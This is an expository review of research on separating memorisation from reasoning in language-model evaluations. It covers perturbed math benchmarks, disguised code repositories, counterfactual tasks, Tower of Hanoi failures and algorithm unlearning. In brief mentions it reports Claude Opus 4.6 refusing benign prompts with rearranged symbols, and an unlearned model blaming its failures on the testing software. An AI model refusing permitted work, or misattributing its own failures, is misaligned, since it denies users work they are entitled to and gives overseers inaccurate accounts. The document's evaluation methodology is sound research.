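In the best-known test of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. Of the 25 models they tested, 21 scored higher on the original questions than on a typical altered set. Changing the numbers lowered the average score more than changing only the names, which made little difference. The team suggested contamination as one explanation, and hypothesised that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning.

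They also thought the variation in scores between the 50 altered sets was remarkable. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the best and worst sets were about 15 points apart. Ivanova and colleagues showed in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that this much variation is normal. If a model has a probability p of solving each of n questions, the standard deviation of its score is √(p(1−p)/n). Phi-3.5-mini averaged 82% on sets of 100 questions, so its standard deviation would be 3.8 points. The best and worst of 50 such sets would typically be about 17 points apart by chance.

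The fall in the average needs a different explanation, and Ivanova and colleagues found one in a template about a child's toys. The original question has 62 toys in total, but the template draws the total from between 100 and 500, so it can't reproduce the original. They measured how often two models made mistakes when adding numbers of different sizes, and estimated that the larger numbers would lower Phi-3.5-mini's chance of getting all three calculations right from 86.6% to 82.1%. This estimated loss of 4.5 points is for one template, while the model's actual fall on the whole benchmark was 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated loss was only 0.8 points.

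Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked the whole benchmark and found that its numbers tend to be larger than GSM8K's, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. They also retested 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that treats the 50 versions of a question as related rather than independent. The change in score was significant for only 8 models, and for 4 of those it was no longer significant after they accounted for the size of the numbers.

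Further tests suggested different causes for different models. Phi-2 did worse on the altered questions when it had to calculate the answer itself, but not when it could write a short program to do so, so its problem was probably arithmetic. Długosz and colleagues concluded by elimination that Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B relied on patterns learned in training, but they accept that sensitivity to the format of the prompt could produce similar results.

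These criticisms weaken the original claim but don't overturn it. If the changes had made no difference to any model, about one of the 20 would have shown a significant result by chance, but eight did. A test built on 100 questions can easily miss a fall of 3 points, so the other 12 models may also have done worse. GSM-Symbolic is good evidence that some small models of 2024 did slightly worse on altered problems, but it provides little evidence about the cause.

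### Details that may not be irrelevant

Mirzadeh and colleagues found that accuracy fell much more when they added a detail that should not affect the answer. Phi-3-mini's accuracy fell by more than 65%, and GPT-4o's fell from 94.9% to 63.0%. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

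*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions, so Opus 4.6 wrote new details, meant to be irrelevant, for 945 questions. All three models again did much worse. GPT-5.5 then checked whether the details were truly irrelevant and kept only 117 of the 945 questions. One rejected detail was that officials later reclassified 3 of a basketball player's shots as two-pointers, which could well change his total. On the remaining questions, the models' scores fell by 0 to 2 points, which is within the margin of error.

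This result probably overcorrects. A language model chose which details were clearly irrelevant, and other language models are likely to find the same details easy to ignore. A second judge kept 36% of the questions, compared with 12% for the first, so the line between irrelevant and ambiguous isn't clear, although the falls were within the margin of error under both judges. Testing the questions on people would be a better check, because if most people also subtract the small kiwis, the problem is in the question's wording.

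### When the usual method stops working

Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, distinguished changes that keep a problem's method from changes that make that method fail. Twelve doctoral students took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH and wrote two new versions of each, both with new answers. One version can be solved in the same way as the original. The other looks almost the same as the original but needs a different, harder method.

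One original problem seats ten people at a round table, picks three at random, and asks for the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people and 10 ways to choose three neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. Changing ten people to twelve keeps the method the same and gives 12/220, or 3/55. In the harder version from *MATH-Perturb*, the three people present in a specific order, and the problem asks for the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore be in the middle. There are 10 choices of middle seat and 2 ways to order the neighbours, out of 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reasoned that the three must be sitting together and gave the original answer of 1/12.

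The table shows some of the results, as accuracy in percent.

| Model | Original | Same method works | Same method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

Most models lost little when the method still worked, unlike the deliberately contaminated small models described earlier, whose scores collapsed when the problems changed.

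MetaMath is the exception, and its scores show a pattern typical of memorisation. Of the 279 problems, 164 come from MATH's practice set, which developers may legitimately train on, and 115 from its test set. MetaMath solved 32.3% of the original practice problems and 5.2% of the original test problems. When the details changed but the method stayed the same, it solved 7.3% and 7.8%, so its advantage on the practice problems disappeared. The test problems act as a control, because their score would also have fallen if the new versions had been harder. Llama 3.1 8B shows a weaker form of the same pattern, falling from 45.1% to 35.4% on the practice problems and rising slightly on the test problems.

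All 18 models did worse in the last column, but these falls are harder to interpret because the new problems were designed to be more difficult. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) raises this as an objection, because the comparison can't separate the difficulty of the new problem from the effect of its misleading resemblance to the old one.

Huang and colleagues tried to separate memorisation from other causes of error by reading the models' mistakes. They inspected 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all on problems where the model had solved an easier version, and attributed 8 of o1-mini's (40%) and 5 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's (25%) to memorisation. The classification took some judgement. In one case, o1-mini listed every solution to an equation when the question asked for the smallest. The original question had asked for all of them, but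 a careless solver who had never seen it might make the same mistake.

An experiment with prompts gives better evidence that a familiar solution can mislead a model. Huang and colleagues showed each model the original problem and its solution before the harder version. This helped on many problems but made the models fail others they had solved without it, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. The larger models were misled more often than the small ones. The familiar solution was in the prompt, not the training data, so the experiment shows only that a stored solution could mislead a model in the same way.

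### Results for newer models

Newer models differ greatly in how much accuracy they lose on altered tasks. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applies 13 changes to the text of AIME problems without changing the mathematics. GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%, while the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking lost 47%. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to process prompts with rearranged symbols, which could be mistaken for memorisation if only the score were considered. The open models' losses are also ambiguous, because a model has to decode the altered text before it can start on the mathematics.

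*RIDE* (2025) describes rewritten contest problems on which even GPT-5 did worse. But the rewriting deliberately makes the problems harder, using item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty from who gets it right. Lower scores are therefore expected even without memorisation.

For code, *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (2026) uses CruxEval, a public test in which a model predicts what a short Python function does with a given input. GPT-5.2 scored 99.1% on the original inputs and 19.5 percentage points lower on altered ones. Gemini 3 Pro did slightly better on the altered inputs, so those inputs can't be much harder for every model. GPT-5.2 may have learned some of the original answers, but it may also be worse at tracing unusual inputs.

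Some altered inputs make the function crash, so the usual assumption that it returns a value no longer holds. Gemini 3 Pro correctly predicted a crash only about half the time. A model can therefore be reliable when the input changes but still miss a change that makes the usual approach fail.

### Disguising a code repository

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, altered SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from public Python projects. The model works as an agent that can search the project's files, run commands and edit the code. It solves a task if its changes pass tests it can't see.

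They first checked whether models already knew the tasks. A model received a task's ID number and a small part of the bug report, but not the code. Human experts gradually revealed more of the report and checked whether the model produced correct details it had not yet been given. For every model, they found such evidence for more than 65% of the tasks. For more than 18%, the model recalled part of the actual fix or its tests.

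The 65% figure needs a baseline because it includes tasks where the model named only the right file or function, which someone who knows a project well can often guess from a bug report. The 18% figure is stronger evidence of memorisation, but an expert can also work out a short fix from a good description. Running the same procedure on bugs reported after the models' release would show how much a model can guess without memorisation.

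Chen and colleagues then built SchrodingerRepo, a system that disguises the project at four levels:

1. Reword the bug report. One language model rewrites it, and another checks that no essential information is missing.
2. Rename the project's files, classes and functions. For example, QuerySet, a class in the web framework Django, becomes LedgerSuite, and "Query" becomes "Ledger" in other names too. Names from Python itself and from outside libraries stay the same. The system translates everything the agent reads and types, so the real files don't change.
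3. Reorder the definitions within a file, where this doesn't affect how the code runs.
4. Rewrite the code around the bug so that it does the same thing in a different form.

Because of the cost, they applied levels 3 and 4 only to the files or code changed by the gold patch, the human fix used as the reference. They ran the project's tests to confirm that working features still worked and the bug remained. People also checked 100 randomly chosen tasks for each level.

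The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Version | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.6 | 46.8 | 72.8 | 56.7 |
| 1. Reworded report | 44.6 | 46.8 | 70.8 | – |
| 2. New names | 37.2 | 40.4 | 66.8 | – |
| 3. New order | 43.0 | 43.4 | 72.0 | – |
| 4. Rewritten code | 43.4 | 44.6 | 70.0 | – |
| All four | 36.2 | 35.6 | 66.8 | 42.3 |

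With all four changes, scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. Gemini's score fell the most, but its result isn't comparable with the others because it was tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of recall. Of the four changes, renaming lowered scores the most for each of the three models that Chen and colleagues tested level by level. DeepSeek scored no lower with all four changes than with new names alone. Rewording the report made almost no difference, so the models didn't depend on its exact text.

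The agents also took more actions on the disguised tasks than on the originals. GPT-5.4-mini's average rose 76%, from 11.3 to 19.8, and DeepSeek's more than doubled. Over 80% of the extra actions went into finding and understanding the relevant code, and the rest into editing and testing.

In one Django task, the bug was that Django overwrote a method a user had defined. In the original version, the agent searched for the method's usual name in the folder where Django keeps its models, found the faulty line quickly, and finished in 37 actions. In the disguised version, it listed the files, searched the code and the tests, and built a small example to check its understanding. It took 217 actions and arrived at the same fix.

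### Did the disguise make the tasks harder?

Chen and colleagues checked for added difficulty by disguising 110 fresh tasks from SWE-rebench, all of them newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model solved 17.27% of them with the disguise and 17.27% without it. By the formula above:

excess fall = (46.8 − 35.6) − (17.27 − 17.27) = 11.2 points

They conclude that the disguise doesn't make tasks harder to solve. The control is too small to show this. A score of 17.27% is 19 of the 110 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the disguise cost GPT-5.4-mini 24% of its successes (11.2 out of 46.8). If it did so purely by making the tasks harder, and cost the same share of the 19, the model would lose four or five tasks. The standard error of the count is about as large:

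√(110 × 0.173 × 0.827) ≈ 4 tasks

The score can therefore stay the same even if the altered tasks are harder. The control makes a flat loss of 11 points unlikely, since that would have left only about 7 successes. But to detect a proportional loss 80% of the time, a tester would need roughly 1,200 fresh tasks in each condition, or fewer if they used the same tasks in both and compared the results task by task.

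The number of actions is more informative, as it rose by 8% on the fresh tasks and by 76% on the old ones. Familiar names apparently save the agent much more work in the old projects. But a model can be familiar with a project without having memorised the fix for any particular bug. Django's names appear in manuals, tutorials and the code of many websites, and knowing them is a legitimate advantage for a programmer. Among the fresh tasks, too, Chen and colleagues found that the extra work was greater in older and more widely used projects. Disguising new bugs in Django would help to separate the effect of knowing the project from that of having memorised the fixes. If scores fell as much on those as on the old Django bugs, familiarity with the project would be enough to explain the result.

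Invented names may also remove legitimate clues, because programmers choose names that describe what the code does. "QuerySet" suggests the results of a database query, whereas "LedgerSuite" suggests accounting, so the new name is misleading as well as unfamiliar. Other replacements in the Django example, such as "storage_engine" for the database folder, keep the meaning fairly well. A better experiment would test the model with the original names, with synonyms, and with meaningless names. The drop in score from the original names to the synonyms would measure the effect of familiarity, and the further drop with meaningless names would measure how much the clues help.

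### Inconsistent answers to new questions

Models sometimes solve a question and fail a close variant even when they have seen neither before, so this pattern alone does not prove memorisation. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with one original and three variants that differ in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

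The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family, they averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Much of this gap would appear even if errors fell at random, because a model that is right 97% of the time would then get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

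Kelly and colleagues wrote the original questions themselves in mid-2026, so stored answers are an unlikely cause of the inconsistency. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The team kept a question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once, so the test exaggerates how often models fail on easy questions in general.

To show memorisation, a tester has to find that a model fails more often on altered questions than on the originals. Suppose a model solves exactly one question in each of 40 pairs, each made up of a published original and an equally hard variant. If the model is merely unreliable, it should solve the original in about 20 pairs. If it solves the original in 35, chance is not a plausible explanation.

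## What reproducing a standard algorithm shows

Writing a correct program for quicksort (a standard way to sort a list) or Dijkstra's algorithm (a standard way to find the shortest route) is very weak evidence that a model understands the algorithm, though people often treat it as a sign that it does. The training data contains so many copies of these programs that a model could produce them without being able to do anything else with them.

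Bayes' rule, used earlier for exposure, shows how weak it is. The factor that changes the odds is now:

P(result | usable method) / P(result | stored text only)

The table uses invented numbers and starts from an even chance.

| Test | Pass rate with a usable method | Pass rate with stored text only | Chance of a usable method after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write Dijkstra's algorithm | 99% | 95% | 51% | 17% |
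| Adapt it to a changed rule | 80% | 10% | 89% | 18% |

It would be informative if a model failed to reproduce a standard algorithm, but capable models almost never do. A useful test is one that a model would probably fail if it had only memorised the text.

### Six tests on one algorithm

Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route from a starting point to every other place on a map. It records the shortest distance found so far to each place. At each step, it picks the place with the shortest distance that isn't yet final, makes that distance final, and checks whether going through that place shortens the route to any of its neighbours. Suppose a map has five one-way roads: S to A, A to B and B to T each have length 1, S to B has length 5, and S to T has length 10. Starting from S, the algorithm finalises a distance of 1 for A, then 2 for B, then 3 for T.

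A tester can ask a model to do six things with it:

1. Write it. A pass shows that the model can produce the program, which it may have copied whole. A failure suggests that it has neither the text nor the method.
2. Trace it on unusual input. The model lists the places in the order the algorithm settles them, with their costs. A pass shows that it can carry out the steps. It may have stored the trace of a textbook's example, so the map should be random, with odd labels and perhaps a place that no road reaches. A failure may be only a slip.
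3. Recognise where it applies. The tester gives the probability that each link in a computer network works, and asks for the most reliable route. Taking −log of each probability turns this into a cheapest-route problem. A pass suggests that the model can match the method to a problem that doesn't name it, and a failure suggests that it needs the name as a prompt. But this disguise is itself a common exercise, so the model may have stored it too.
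4. Adapt it to a changed rule. Suppose a route may use at most two roads. The cheapest route to T is now S–B–T, which costs 6. A model that answers 3 has ignored the limit. An answer of 10 suggests that it kept only one cost for each place, so that the cheap two-road route to B replaced the direct road it still needed. The correct method keeps a separate cost for each number of roads used. A model may have stored this too, because finding the cheapest flight with a limited number of stops is a well-known interview question. A second, less usual change makes that less likely to help.
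5. Say when it fails. Textbooks warn that the algorithm can fail if some costs are negative, so a model can pass by repeating the warning. Asking for an example is harder. If S to A costs 2, S to B costs 5 and B to A costs −4, the algorithm settles A at 2, although the route through B costs 1. The tester can also ask about a map where the warning doesn't apply. If only roads out of the start have negative costs, and no road leads back there, the algorithm still works, because every route uses exactly one of those roads. A model that knows only the warning will probably get this wrong.
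6. Find a planted bug. Suppose the program makes a place's cost final when it first sees the place, rather than when that place is the cheapest one left. On the first map it then gives 10 for T instead of 3. A pass suggests that the model can connect a line of code to its purpose, but it may only have compared the program with a stored copy. To guard against this, the tester can add harmless differences from the usual version and ask for an input that exposes the bug. A model that flags the harmless differences is probably comparing texts.

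Passing several of these tests is stronger evidence than passing one, but the factors can't simply be multiplied, because one good tutorial might contain the answers to several of them. None of the tests shows whether a model could have found the algorithm on its own. *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* (2026) investigates this by first making a model unlearn the algorithm.

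*AlgBench* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply known algorithms to new problems. Experienced programming contestants wrote over 3,000 problems, each needing exactly one of 27 algorithms. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale solved 92% of the problems that need only methods such as recursion or plain search. It solved 69% of those that need a greedy algorithm, which makes the best local choice at each step, as Dijkstra's does, and 49% of a group that is mostly dynamic programming, which builds a solution from the solutions to overlapping smaller problems.

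Dynamic programming is also standard textbook material, so the low score is probably not due to a lack of exposure. A more likely reason is that programmers have to redesign it for each problem, whereas binary search changes little. Sun and colleagues blame training that rewards correct answers without teaching why a method fits. The scores alone can't establish this, because the dynamic programming problems may be harder.

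Small models can fail completely at tracing an algorithm. *Closed-Loop Graph Algorithm Execution with Small Language Models* (2026) reports that two models with no extra training on the task never completed a run correctly in 1,800 attempts at six graph algorithms, including Dijkstra's. Asking the models for a short rationale before each action did not help.

### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

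*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) kept the procedure for a task the same but changed a convention that the task normally relies on. One task was adding two-digit numbers in bases other than 10. In base 9, a column carries at nine instead of ten, so 45 + 37 is 83 rather than 82. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent. The last column comes from a check that the model understood the base, in which it had to give the number after a given one.

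| Base | Told to reason step by step | Also shown 16 worked examples | Gives the next number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2 | 99.9 | 98.0 |
| 9 | 38.6 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| 10 | 98.2 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| 11 | 56.5 | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| 16 | 74.0 | 88.7 | 100.0 |

Without worked examples, GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to 10 but rarer. This suggests that its skill depended partly on how often it had seen a base in training. But examples removed most of the gap, so it could largely carry out the procedure once shown how.

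Wu, Qiu and colleagues found a similar drop in programming. Python counts the positions in a list from 0, and they invented a version called ThonPy that counts from 1. When GPT-4 predicted what a program would output, its accuracy fell from 73.5% in Python to 24.8% in ThonPy, although it got 90.9% of much simpler ThonPy questions right. When it wrote programs for HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, its success rate on a single try fell from 82.5% to 40.5% on the 53 tasks where the change mattered most directly. The researchers conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They also accept that an unfamiliar rule can make a task harder, and that people with little time might do worse too.

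McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, found the same kind of effect with ciphers that shift every letter by a fixed number of places. A shift of 13, known as rot-13, is common on the internet and turns "cat" into "png". A shift of 2 follows the same procedure but is rare, and turns "cat" into "ecv". After accounting for sentence length and how predictable the words were, the researchers found that GPT-4 did significantly better with the common shift, both in encoding and decoding.

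Reasoning models, which write out many steps of working before they answer, reduce this effect but don't remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1 did much better than earlier models on rare versions of common tasks, but was still more accurate on the common versions.

Three later reasoning models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, were still worse at adding binary numbers than decimal ones in Raju and Netrapalli's *A Model of Errors in Transformers* (2026). Unfamiliarity with binary is one possible cause, but long strings of 0s and 1s may also be harder to keep track of.

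### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and a few lines of code can print it. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked reasoning models to list every move without using tools, and ran each model 25 times for each number of discs.

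| Discs | Moves needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right nearly every time |
| 7 | 127 | Models could still be right more than half the time |
| 8 | 255 | DeepSeek-R1 was right 18.2% of the time |
| 9 | 511 | DeepSeek-R1 had fallen to about zero |
| 10 | 1,023 | Accuracy was about zero, with the first error typically near move 100 |

The models did no better when the prompt included the algorithm. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit in following logical steps, since carrying out a given method should be easier than finding one. But the algorithm almost certainly appeared many times in the models' training data, so including it in the prompt may have added no new information.

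To answer that objection, the team repeated the test with Checkers Jumping, a less familiar puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places, and again found no improvement. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the algorithm they supplied tries legal moves and backs up when it gets stuck, so the model still had to search for the solution.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, raised three objections to the experiment.

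The first objection was about output length. Lawsen pointed out that models sometimes cut a long list short and include a note that they have done so. But at about 10 tokens per move, the solution for eight discs takes some 2,550 tokens, and the models were allowed 64,000. Lawsen accepts that accuracy collapsed well before the limit and suggests the models stopped before they had to. Stopping early can't explain wrong moves near the start of the list. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested the objection in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight discs.

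The objection about unsolvable puzzles was correct. In River Crossing, another of the puzzles, pairs of people must cross a river under rules about who may be left together. With a boat that holds three, no solution exists for six or more pairs, but the original experiment counted these cases as failures. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat that holds four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped the cases with six or more pairs, but they note that their models mostly failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

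Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the Tower of Hanoi solution for 15 discs, which has 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. The models could therefore produce the procedure, but this is the weakest of the six tests above. The puzzle is a standard exercise in programming courses, so the models may have recited the program without understanding it.

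### Knowing the steps and carrying them out

A model can have the right procedure and still make a mistake while following it. In *BeyondBench* (2025), the small model Qwen3-4B started a seven-disc Tower of Hanoi puzzle correctly but went wrong at move 23, when it put disc 5 on top of the smaller disc 3. It then listed illegal moves for 40 more steps and declared the puzzle solved at move 63, although the solution takes 127 moves.

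Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated this kind of failure by removing the need to plan. They gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named words one at a time and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right. But without written reasoning, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in over half the runs.

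Small error rates add up over many steps, as when a model recites a long solution. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing about 693 steps, roughly ten times as many.

However, independent errors at a constant rate don't fully explain the Hanoi results. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the five-disc puzzle 97% of the time and the eight-disc puzzle 77% of the time, but the tested models went from near-perfect to near zero. Their error rate per move must have been higher on the longer puzzles.

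Sinha and colleagues found that this can happen because a model's earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. But reasoning models were largely unaffected, so this effect probably doesn't explain the Hanoi results. Reasoning models also generally completed many more steps before failing. In a single response, GPT-5 completed over 2,100 steps of the running total, and Claude 4 Sonnet, the next best, completed 432.

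Raju and Netrapalli suggest another explanation. They gave models a rule that fixes every move in a ten-disc puzzle, and numbered the discs in random order so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy still collapsed as they asked for more moves. They propose that small errors in how the network weights earlier tokens build up until it produces a wrong one. In a simple case, their formula for the accuracy over c moves reduces to:

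accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

If the noise, r, is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% for 50 moves, 63% for 100 and 22% for 200. Accuracy can therefore collapse suddenly because errors build up gradually, without any change in how the model reasons.

The formula fitted most of the researchers' tasks well, though other causes could produce a similar curve. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once the prompt forced the model to follow one fixed procedure. The researchers suspect that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. If so, correct answers on short sums don't show that a model has one method that works at every length.

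Dividing the work into single steps can prevent slips from building up. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle for 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. A separate call to a model produced each move, and software passed on the position of the discs. For each move, the software collected answers until one was k votes ahead. If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the chance that the right answer wins is:

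1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each vote is correct 99% of the time, requiring a lead of three votes would give the system a 34% chance of finishing without an error, and requiring a lead of four would raise that chance to 99%. The result shows that models can be very reliable on single moves, but not that one model could keep track of the whole puzzle.

Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) used a similar method on Checkers Jumping, with a strategy that requires no search. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces on each side, 16% with 12 and none with 13. It got most moves right almost every time, but got a few wrong more than half the time. Its typical mistake was to choose a correct move and then leave out a piece when copying a long row of identical ones. Letting the model work out several moves ahead, and combining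 those predictions, raised its success rate with 13 pieces to 76%.

To find out whether a failed trace was a slip, a tester can ask the model for single steps from several positions. If the model gets nearly all of them right, it can apply the method but not sustain it over a full trace. If it repeatedly fails at one kind of step, the tester can write out the position more clearly, for instance by numbering the pieces. If the model still fails, that is better evidence that it has the method wrong.

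### When the model can run code

Running a program removes most slips because the computer carries out the steps. A model that writes a correct Tower of Hanoi program can use it to list a million moves as easily as seven. External memory can help in a similar way. *To Infinity and Beyond* (2025) reports that small models trained to use a search tool solved a reasoning task on networks of 1,000 points, larger than those in their training data.

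If a model can write and run a program, its poor step-by-step execution matters much less to someone who only needs the answer. But tools also change what the score measures. Shojaee and colleagues barred them because programs for their puzzles were probably in the training data. With tools, the original Hanoi task becomes a request for a standard program, so passing it is only weak evidence of understanding.

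Code can also hide gaps in an argument. A calculation that confirms a pattern for the first thousand numbers doesn't prove it for all of them, so a correct final answer may come with no valid argument. *From Proof to Program* (2025) describes a flaw of this kind that gets worse as models run code more often, sometimes signalled by phrases such as "one numerically finds". On a set of mathematics problems chosen to encourage the use of code, Claude Opus 4 ran code on 99.8% and GPT-5 on 73.7%.

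A tester who allows code should therefore change the rules so that the standard program gives the wrong answer. For example, banning moves between the two outer pegs in the Tower of Hanoi raises the shortest solution for three discs from 7 moves to 26. That variant is also in textbooks, so a better test would add a restriction that the tester invents, such as letting one of the discs visit the middle peg only once. The tester would first need to check by computer that a solution exists.

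## Removing the knowledge and seeing whether the model can rebuild it

Testing whether a model could have come up with a standard method by itself requires a model that doesn't know the method. Researchers have tried making an existing model forget the method, and training a model only on text from before the method existed. Both are substitutes for the comparison with a model trained without the method.

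A model that rebuilds a method it has really lost can do more than recall it. This doesn't show how the model normally answers, since a model that could work out Dijkstra's algorithm may still recite it whenever it can. Failure to rebuild a method is weaker evidence that the model can only recall it, because most programmers could not have invented Dijkstra's algorithm, yet many of them use and adapt it competently.

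### Making a model forget an algorithm

Zhao, Luo and colleagues ran this test in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?* on 20 algorithms and three open models: Google's Gemma 4 12B and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 4B. The "Thinking" version of Qwen reasons at length before it answers, and the "Instruct" version doesn't. For each algorithm, they put a fresh copy of each model through three kinds of training:

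1. Learning to say "I don't know". At the start, nearly every answer reveals the algorithm, so reinforcement learning would have nothing to reward. The team replaced the algorithm's name with a random string in about 3,000 questions, collected the model's puzzled replies, put the real name back and fine-tuned the model on the result.
2. Reinforcement learning. The model writes 16 answers to each of 40 to 60 questions. Some name the algorithm and ask what it does, and others describe a problem and ask for a method. A second language model gives 1 to a readable answer that reveals nothing about the algorithm and 0 to any other. The team made each answer begin with a claim to remember the algorithm, so that the model could not succeed just by learning to open with a refusal.
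3. Practice on everything else. About 20,000 ordinary coding and mathematics examples keep the model's other abilities in place.

The training minimises a sum of two losses, with λ set to 1:

L = L(forget) + λ · L(retain)

The team measured the forgetting rate by asking roughly 50 more questions about each algorithm and calculating the share of answers that showed no knowledge of it.

The model then got a programming problem for which the forgotten algorithm is the best known solution. The prompt included a speed requirement for the program and an instruction to find a new method. The model could run Python code and had up to 20 rounds. After each failed submission, the same unlearned model, acting as a critic, explained what had gone wrong. Each model made 128 attempts per algorithm at each of three hint levels, spread over eight versions of the problem.

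A program passed the tests if it gave correct answers about as fast as a reference program. People also read every program that passed and rejected some. One task is to find the value that makes up more than half of a list. Gemma wrote a program that checked 64 randomly chosen entries, which passed the tests but can fail by chance.

### What the models recovered

The table gives the average share of attempts that succeeded, in percent, before and after unlearning.

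| Model | No hint, before | No hint, after | Step-by-step hints, before | Step-by-step hints, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 80.7 | 30.1 | 79.3 | 72.5 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 38.0 | 6.6 | 44.8 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 80.3 | 35.2 | 84.3 | 73.2 |

Nine of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any of the three models without hints. Only the condition without hints tests invention, because even the shorter hints reveal a lot. The short hint for Dijkstra's algorithm, for example, describes the step that the algorithm repeats, which is nearly the whole method.

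The "before" columns show that some failures have nothing to do with forgetting. Strassen's algorithm multiplies large tables of numbers using seven smaller multiplications instead of the eight the obvious method needs. Even before unlearning, Qwen3 4B Thinking never produced it without the full recipe, and it succeeded only 38.3% of the time with the recipe. Its failure after unlearning therefore doesn't show whether it can invent.

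In an earlier version of the experiment, with ten algorithms, Zhao and colleagues varied the critic. Qwen3 4B Thinking succeeded in 9.5% of attempts with no critic, 21.8% when it criticised its own work and 34.8% with the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 as critic. Without a critic, its answers got shorter from round to round, and it sometimes attributed its failures to the testing software. DeepSeek had instructions not to reveal the solution, but a critic that knows the answer can still steer a model towards it. The critic seems to help mainly with ideas the model already has. In the later version, extra rounds soon stopped recovering new algorithms, while extra attempts from scratch recovered more.

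### Were the successes really inventions?

The unlearned models may still have remembered some of the removed knowledge. The model that forgot Dijkstra's algorithm least had a forgetting rate of 72.1%, meaning it still showed knowledge of the algorithm in more than a quarter of its answers to direct questions. It recovered the algorithm in 55.5% of attempts, and memory could explain many of these successes.

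Other successes are harder to explain this way. The models also recovered three algorithms for which the forgetting rate was 100%:

- Euclid's algorithm finds the largest number that divides two others by repeatedly taking remainders. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, so the answer is 6.
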